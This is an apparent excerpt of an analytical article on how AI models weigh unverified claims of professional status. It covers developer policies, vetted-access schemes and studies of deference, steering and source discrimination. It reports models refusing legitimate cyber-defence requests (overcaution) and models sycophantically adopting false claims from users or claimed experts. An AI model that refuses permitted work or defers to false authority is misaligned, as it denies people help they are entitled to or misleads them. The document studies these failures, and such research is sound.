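The model can often adjust what it includes instead of either answering in full or refusing. If a user who says they are a nurse asks about overdoses, the model can give the standard dose limit, the signs of an overdose and advice on when to call for help, which would also be useful to a worried relative. It can lower the harm by leaving out details that few nurses need.

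### What the developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can fulfil others even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage. In a case close to the nurse's, the constitution says Claude can say more about maximum doses when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but should remember that people sometimes pose as doctors to get such answers.

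OpenAI relies more on fixed boundaries. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to give detailed steps for making weapons or illegal drugs, whatever the context. A user who claims to be a chemist could get a general overview of methamphetamine, as anyone could, but not a recipe.

Outside those boundaries, OpenAI told models to assume good intentions. If a user says they run a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, the model should list common ones without detailed instructions. The model doesn't need proof that the shop exists. OpenAI accepted that someone might misuse the list, because withholding everything with a possible bad use would be impractical.

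Another of OpenAI's examples involves a description that the model can't check. A user says he is a 41-year-old father of two and asks the model to change his mind about a political candidate. The model should offer general arguments, but not persuasion tailored to him. Otherwise, OpenAI explained, people could get around the ban on targeted persuasion by pretending to be the person they wanted to influence.

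The October 2026 revision keeps the same basic approach. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and concluded that the red lines were unchanged and the order of authority was fundamentally the same. An unverified nurse asking about a sedative is a hard case, and Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

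The revision does add guidance on context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should distinguish what a user said from what they inferred themselves. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, they should state their assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. Similarly, a model could tell the nurse that its answer assumes a monitored hospital patient, which the nurse never mentioned. KIberblick also notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the document.

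OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues for relying on instructions and rules because the company would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale if its models chose which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society. A fixed boundary also prevents users from getting more help by inventing a role, but it gives a real toxicologist no more help than a stranger. Anthropic's approach can help the toxicologist, but it depends on the model's estimate of how many people claiming that role are genuine, and the model rarely has data on that.

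### Who is responsible for a lie

Both companies place much of the responsibility on people who misuse an answer. In the 2025 document, OpenAI said that when someone obtains information through an innocent framing and then misuses it, this is human misuse, not AI misbehaviour. OpenAI could respond by taking action against the user's account. Anthropic asks Claude to be more careful about harm it would cause directly than about harm that someone else freely chooses to cause. By analogy, Anthropic considers a locksmith who breaks into a house more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

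A user who lies about being a nurse deserves most of the blame for what follows, but that doesn't make the harm any smaller, so a model should still count all of it when deciding whether to answer. Holding users responsible can reduce the number of lies, though. People who could lose an account in their own name have more reason to be honest than anonymous users, who have little to lose, and this raises g.

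### When defenders said they had permission

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied how models treat people who really have permission. They analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama-3.3-70B (6.6%).

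Saying that they had permission didn't help the students. The table compares refusal rates for prompts with and without signs of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team", the usual name for the defenders:

| Prompts | Authorisation stated | Authorisation not stated |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Prompts with attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 50.0% | 28.7% |

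The 50% figure is very uncertain because the paper's other rates imply that only about ten prompts contained both attack vocabulary and a sign of authorisation.

Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. A justification may alert the model that a request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often falsely claim permission. The second would justify suspicion if attackers claimed permission more often than defenders, since the claim would then have a likelihood ratio below 1. The experiment can't show whether attackers do this, because it included no requests from them. It measures how much refusals hinder defenders, but not how much harm those refusals prevent.

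Students may also have mentioned their permission mainly when asking for something sensitive. To check this, the researchers had a model remove the signs of authorisation from prompts, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests the wording itself contributed to the refusals. But the researchers describe rewriting prompts that models had already refused, and they don't report how many of those the models would have answered if asked again unchanged.

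The labels were also rough. A program assigned them by searching for keywords, and it counted phrases such as "our network" as signs of authorisation. When three of the researchers read 200 responses, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had counted 50%, so the true refusal rates were probably lower than reported. Authorisation also explained little of the overall pattern. Together with attack vocabulary, it predicted refusals with a score of only 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. A numerical summary of each prompt's meaning scored 0.83.

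The type of task made a larger difference. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. Attackers and defenders use much of the same language for the first two tasks, so the models seem to have refused defensive requests that resembled attacks.

### Checking the role before the conversation

A company can check a user's role without relying on what the user tells the model. A hospital can restrict a chatbot to staff with a work account. A developer can require organisations to apply for access, investigate them before approving it, and withdraw it if someone misuses the model. These checks can take days, while a model in a conversation usually has to decide within seconds.

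Anthropic uses such a process for its strongest public models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version. OpenAI also runs trusted-access programmes for vetted users.

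With this arrangement, Anthropic decides whether to approve a biomedical laboratory's application, so the laboratory doesn't have to persuade Fable that it is a laboratory. The decision doesn't depend on how any one message sounds.

Approval shows which organisation is asking, but not always who is typing or why. An employee might share a login or have a private motive. Suppose 1 in 100 people using approved accounts isn't a genuine professional. Then g is 0.99, so the model could share the unpublished dose limit from the earlier example, but not the information that could do 100 times as much harm, which required a g of 0.995. A developer may therefore need to keep some limits even for approved users.

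Approval also doesn't show that a particular statement is true. In the earlier calculation, a verified engineer's word raised the model's belief that the wall carried no load only to 0.59. A toxicologist with approved access can misremember a dose. The model should explain more to verified professionals, but it shouldn't agree with them more readily than their accuracy warrants. Agreeing too readily could be dangerous in a hospital, and the models that Ping and colleagues tested gave in to false medical claims more often when the user claimed to be a physician.

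### Professionals without institutional backing

Granting access through organisations disadvantages genuine experts who work alone. An agency nurse may know as much as a colleague at a large hospital but have no employer to apply on their behalf. Independent security researchers have the same problem, as do doctors in countries whose professional registers a developer can't search. Campbell and colleagues add that restrictions may burden defenders more than attackers, who can use tools without safeguards.

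Accepting everyone's word can do more harm than good. Suppose 1,000 nurses and 900 pretenders ask for the unpublished dose limit, and 600 of the nurses work for approved hospitals. Answering everyone would do 1,000 units of good and 1,800 of harm. Answering only the approved nurses would do 600 units of good and almost no harm. Refusing everyone would do neither good nor harm. Answering only the approved nurses is the best of the three policies, but it means refusing 400 nurses for reasons unrelated to their competence.

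A developer could reduce that loss by also accepting applications from individuals and checking their licences. If this admitted 300 of the remaining 400 nurses and 30 pretenders, it would add 300 units of good and 60 of harm. The licence check would still exclude skilled people without a licence, such as many self-taught security researchers. For them, a developer might instead accept a record of responsibly reported security flaws.

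The argument for helping unverified defenders is strongest when attackers can easily get equivalent help elsewhere, because the model's answer then adds little harm. The argument is weaker when the model can provide something that tools without safeguards can't.

Many professionals also wouldn't need approval if models judged requests more accurately. Most of the students' questions about securing a server would be reasonable from anyone who owned one. Campbell and colleagues propose that developers measure both how often models help with harmful requests and how often they refuse legitimate users. A developer that measured only harmful help could improve its score by refusing more people without noticing how many of them were defenders.

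## Making a model discriminate better

Pretenders cannot fool a model that ignores everyone who claims expertise, but the model also loses what real experts could tell it. Discrimination means trusting reliable sources more and unreliable ones less, so an intervention that lowers trust in everyone does not improve discrimination.

### Accepting less and judging better

Measuring discrimination takes two rates. The hit rate is the share of correct expert claims that a model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Suppose a test contains 100 correct and 100 wrong claims about walls, all from people who say they are structural engineers:

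| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 60% | 130 |
| After an intervention that lowers all trust | 50% | 20% | 130 |
| After an intervention that lowers only misplaced trust | 88% | 20% | 168 |
| A model that rejects every claim | 0% | 0% | 100 |

Both interventions cut the false-alarm rate from 60% to 20%, so they would look equally good in an experiment that used only wrong claims. But d′, which measured how well judges separated genuine accounts from fake ones in the Imitation Game, falls from 1.0 to 0.8 after the first intervention and rises to 2.0 after the second.

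Lowering all trust does even more harm when most claims are correct. If engineers are right 85% of the time, the original model makes about 83 correct decisions out of 100. Lowering all trust reduces that to 55, while lowering only misplaced trust raises it to 87.

### Telling a model to check

The cheapest intervention is an instruction. Pradhan and Goley tried three on their workplace threads, in which an analyst whom nobody else supported gave either valid or impossible statistics:

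- A general instruction told the model to think carefully and evaluate every source critically.
- A statistical instruction told it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and to flag any that didn't add up.
- A checklist named the exact checks that would expose the faults, such as the width of a confidence interval.

The table shows the analyst's influence, measured on the same index as before, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (followed completely). Each cell gives the index for valid statistics, then for impossible ones.

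| Model | No instruction | Statistical instruction | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.26 |

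The general instruction never lowered trust in impossible statistics by more than 0.02. The other two instructions lowered it substantially in some models, but every model with a clear drop also lost some trust in valid statistics. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism.

That description is too harsh for some of these results. Under the statistical instruction, Opus's trust in impossible statistics fell by 0.24, while its trust in valid ones fell by only 0.05. The checklist improved discrimination in all six models, widening the average gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics from 0.04 to 0.18. But its effects were unpredictable, as Sonnet lost much of its trust in valid statistics, while Qwen and OLMo came to trust impossible ones more. Pradhan and Goley also point out that the checklist is unrealistic, because whoever writes it has to know the fault in advance.

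### Steering a model away from authority

Activation steering acts on the model's internal states instead of its instructions. The state at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. They record the states for two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether an expert is speaking, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, and they can add it to the model's states or remove it while the model answers a new question. To remove a direction v of length 1 from a state h, they compute:

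new state = h − (h · v) v

Here h · v measures how far the state points along the direction.

Mammen and colleagues built their direction from writing style alone. For about 30 questions in each field, they wrote correct answers in the style of each rank, without mentioning titles. In one pair about gene editing, the high-ranking version mentions "precise double-stranded breaks in DNA", and the low-ranking version compares the process to find-and-replace in Word. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, subtracting the direction brought models' accuracy back towards its normal level. The endorsement contained a title but no expert prose, so this result suggests that models represent an expert's title and an expert's style in related ways.

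Kumar and Chopra fitted separate directions for a "verified source" and for a user who claimed to be a domain expert, each endorsing the same wrong answer. The table shows how removing each direction changed the share of wrong answers the models adopted, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | Source endorses the wrong answer | User endorses the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
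| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The user direction and the source direction are nearly parallel, but removing one leaves most of the other kind of deference in place. OLMo-3.1 is a partial exception, since removing its source direction reduced agreement with users as much as removing its user direction did. Kumar and Chopra also tuned a standard steering method for sycophancy separately for each model, and it lowered agreement with wrong sources by only 3 to 17 points. Making a model less likely to agree with users may therefore leave most of its deference to sources in place.

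Joswin and colleagues got a much less encouraging result. For each question, they subtracted the model's state without a hint from its state after a physician's wrong hint. Adding this difference to the state without a hint, at a single layer, reproduced 63 to 82% of the wrong answers the hint had caused. But adding the average difference across questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random direction. They conclude that models have no general "trust more" direction, which would rule out simple steering as a remedy.

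### Why the steering results differ

Averaging may have removed the information that Joswin and colleagues' test needed. Each question's difference reflects both the physician's title and the option the physician chose. Hints name different options on different questions, so averaging largely cancels out the choices. The remaining signal might mean "trust the hint", but Joswin and colleagues added it to prompts that contained no hint.

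They also ran a fairer version, averaging the difference between a physician's hint and a first-year student's. Adding that average to prompts with hints from lower-ranked people also had a negligible effect, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

The position at which each team measured the states probably matters too. Joswin and colleagues used the last position in the prompt, just before the answer, where a model may already have turned the physician's title into a preference for a particular option. Kumar and Chopra mostly fitted their general authority direction at the endorsement itself, where the state is more likely to represent who is speaking. The choice of layer explains less, because the layer that Joswin and colleagues chose for Llama is in the middle third of the network, where Mammen and colleagues found that steering worked best.

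The studies also used different models and cues. Joswin and colleagues tested a physician's title on models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, while Kumar and Chopra tested the word "verified" on larger models. Even among the larger models, removing the general authority direction worked unevenly, cutting agreement with wrong sources from 43% to 5% in Qwen3.5 but only from 60% to 44% in GPT-OSS and from 59% to 56% in Gemma-4. None of the three teams tried the others' methods on its own prompts, so these explanations remain guesses.

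### Whether correct advice keeps its effect

None of the three studies tested whether steered models still benefited from correct expert advice. Mammen and colleagues report steering results only for wrong endorsements, and Joswin and colleagues used only wrong hints. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge the omission and propose a follow-up that measures whether models reject false claims and whether they use correct evidence. They derived their general authority direction from correct and wrong endorsements together, so removing it probably weakens the influence of both kinds.

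Studies of related interventions give reason to expect this loss. Shapira and colleagues looked for the parameters that made two small models agree with users' false claims, and set 1,000 of them, out of several billion in total, to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept nearly all their general ability, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. A search for the parameters behind trust in reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000. Instructions against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but the more they reduced agreement with users, the more they also reduced agreement with credible sources.

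Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both sides of the trade-off when a user doubts an answer without giving a reason. The cave rate, k, is the share of correct answers that the model abandons, and the correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that it puts right. If the model's accuracy before the challenge is a, the challenge changes its accuracy by:

change = (1 − a) × c − a × k

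Steering the small model Qwen3-4B lowered its cave rate from 6.1% to zero, but also lowered its correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5% and left accuracy unchanged. Lee then tried steering only when another program predicted that the model's answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while a perfect predictor would have raised it by 6.9. Selective steering therefore requires knowing when the model is right, which is the problem it was supposed to solve.

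In this experiment, Lee read the answers before the model could write any reasoning, which may have exaggerated the trade-off. In a separate comparison without steering, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when its replies were limited to 96 tokens (word fragments), and 43% when they were limited to 1,024. Its cave rate rose much less, from 8% to 14%. The same challenge lowered accuracy by 1.3 points with short replies and raised it by 5.7 points with long ones.

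Training can also make a model too resistant to correction. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, in which a user tentatively suggested the right answer. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27 to 47% of these corrections. Models whose reasoning was trained with the paper's own method accepted 65 to 80% and still resisted false suggestions well.

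*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 both a wrong hint and a valid one for each of 500 mathematics problems. A method that checks the reasoning process followed none of the wrong hints and accepted 88% of the valid ones. Four other methods accepted every valid hint but followed 8 to 11% of the wrong ones. If fewer than half of the hints are wrong, the process-checking method makes more wrong decisions about hints than any of the four. Rejecting a valid hint does little harm, though, because the method then solves the problem again.

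### Training a model to use a source's history

A developer can also train a model to consult a source's history before deciding whether to believe it. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, did this with models that see other models' answers. They began with two other models, one always right and one always wrong. Before each new question, they showed the learner the two models' answers from five earlier rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, raised the learner's accuracy.

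However, the learner had hardly used the history. The researchers checked this by swapping the two models' behaviour in the final round, so that the reliable one was wrong. A learner that relied on the history should have done much worse, but one small model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. When both models were wrong in the final round, it fell to 48.7%. The learner was judging the final-round answers, and often followed them even when all of them were wrong.

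Epistemic Context Learning separates the two tasks:

1. The learner sees only the history. It writes a profile of each model and names the most reliable one, and training rewards it for naming the right one.
2. The learner sees its profiles, the new question and the new answers, but no longer the history. Training rewards it for a correct final answer.

This method raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 86.5% to 100% when the other models' reasoning was included. Withholding the new answers in the first step was essential. Adding the reward for naming the reliable model to ordinary one-step training lowered accuracy, because the learner guessed from the current answers which model was reliable.

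The method helped most against deception. In one test, a single model gave correct answers and three others argued for wrong ones. With the two-step method, Gemini 3 Flash answered 98.9% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 87.8% when it saw no history. When the other models were of mixed ability but not deceptive, the method helped the four commercial models answer at most two more questions correctly out of 90.

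Zhou and colleagues define the history as past questions and answers, without marks showing which answers were right. The learner therefore has to judge the old answers itself, which is closer to Kitcher's direct calibration than to Goldman's track record. The history would help little in a field the learner doesn't know. The training also always included one reliable source, so the learner never practiced deciding that no source deserved trust.

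Like any track record, the method can lead a model to trust a source that later misleads it. When the researchers reversed which sources were reliable, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy with the two-step method fell by more than 40%.

### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgement

A model can trust the wrong source because it misjudges how reliable the source is, or because it judges correctly but doesn't use that judgement. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, separated these failures with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked 13 models, none newer than GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a real news site had reported a particular figure, and asked again. The sites ranged from reliable to unreliable, and the figure was either the true answer or a third, half, double or triple that.

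The models hardly distinguished between sites. When two sites gave the same figure, the more reliable one changed the models' answers more only 51 to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity affected the models about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures and resisting false ones, but not at distinguishing between sources.

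To find out why, the researchers had the models rate each site's reliability before reconsidering their answers. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with independent ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the models misjudged many sites. How much a model changed its answer correlated at 0.46 with its own rating of the site, so the models only partly used even their own judgements.

The score of 0.46 is hard to interpret, because a perfect model wouldn't score 1 either. A model that is certain of an answer should keep it whichever site disagrees. About four in five of the figures were also false, whether the site was reliable or not. A careful reader might doubt that a reputable newspaper had tripled a well-known number, and so ignore the attribution. Ashkinaze and colleagues told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the attribution, and got similar results.

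A model that misjudges sources needs better information, such as a professional register or a record of past answers. If a model doesn't use its own judgement, asking it to rate the source first helps a little. This raised the correlation between changes of answer and the sites' actual reliability to 0.09. Telling models to weigh new evidence against their own answer according to the source's reliability also helped them discriminate between sites, but it made them abandon more correct answers.

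### What an adequate test would contain

A test of discrimination needs several things that most of these experiments lack:

| What the test needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Genuine and invented experts | The test can't show whether the model tells them apart |
| Right and wrong claims from both | Distrusting everyone looks like good judgement |
| The same writing style for both | The model can succeed by recognising formal prose |
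| A known accuracy for each kind of source | Nobody can say how far the model should have moved |
| Questions on which the model is unsure | The right decision is often the same whoever is speaking |
| Room to reason before answering | The test may miss mistakes that the model would have corrected |

If a genuine expert and an impostor both write "I am a structural engineer" and nothing else differs, no model could tell them apart. Some versions of the test should therefore include evidence the model can use to do so, such as a register it can search or details of the house that either fit together or don't. Other versions should include no such evidence, and in those the model should give every claimant the same modest weight.

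The most useful questions are those on which the model should change its answer for a verified engineer but not for a speaker with only a 30% chance of being one. With the accuracies used earlier, 85% for the engineer and 60.5% for the other speaker, these are the yes/no questions on which the model is between 60.5% and 85% confident. Researchers can find them by asking the model each candidate question many times without any endorsement.

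Many experiments use only questions the model already answers correctly, which leaves out most of the cases where an expert could help. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that suggestions swayed models more often when the models' original answers were wrong.

The test should also vary the source while keeping the question and answer the same. Guo and colleagues compared hints from professors, friends and dogs, and found that models were much easier to sway on some questions than on others, whatever the source. Across questions, the shift caused by a dog's hint correlated with the shift caused by a friend's hint at 0.86 in Qwen and 0.89 in Gemma. A source that obviously knows nothing is therefore a useful control, because any influence it has can't be due to expertise.

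Finally, the test should include a realistic proportion of wrong claims. If engineers are right about 85 walls in 100 in reality but only 50 in 100 in the test, the model that scores best will trust engineers too little when somebody asks about an actual wall.
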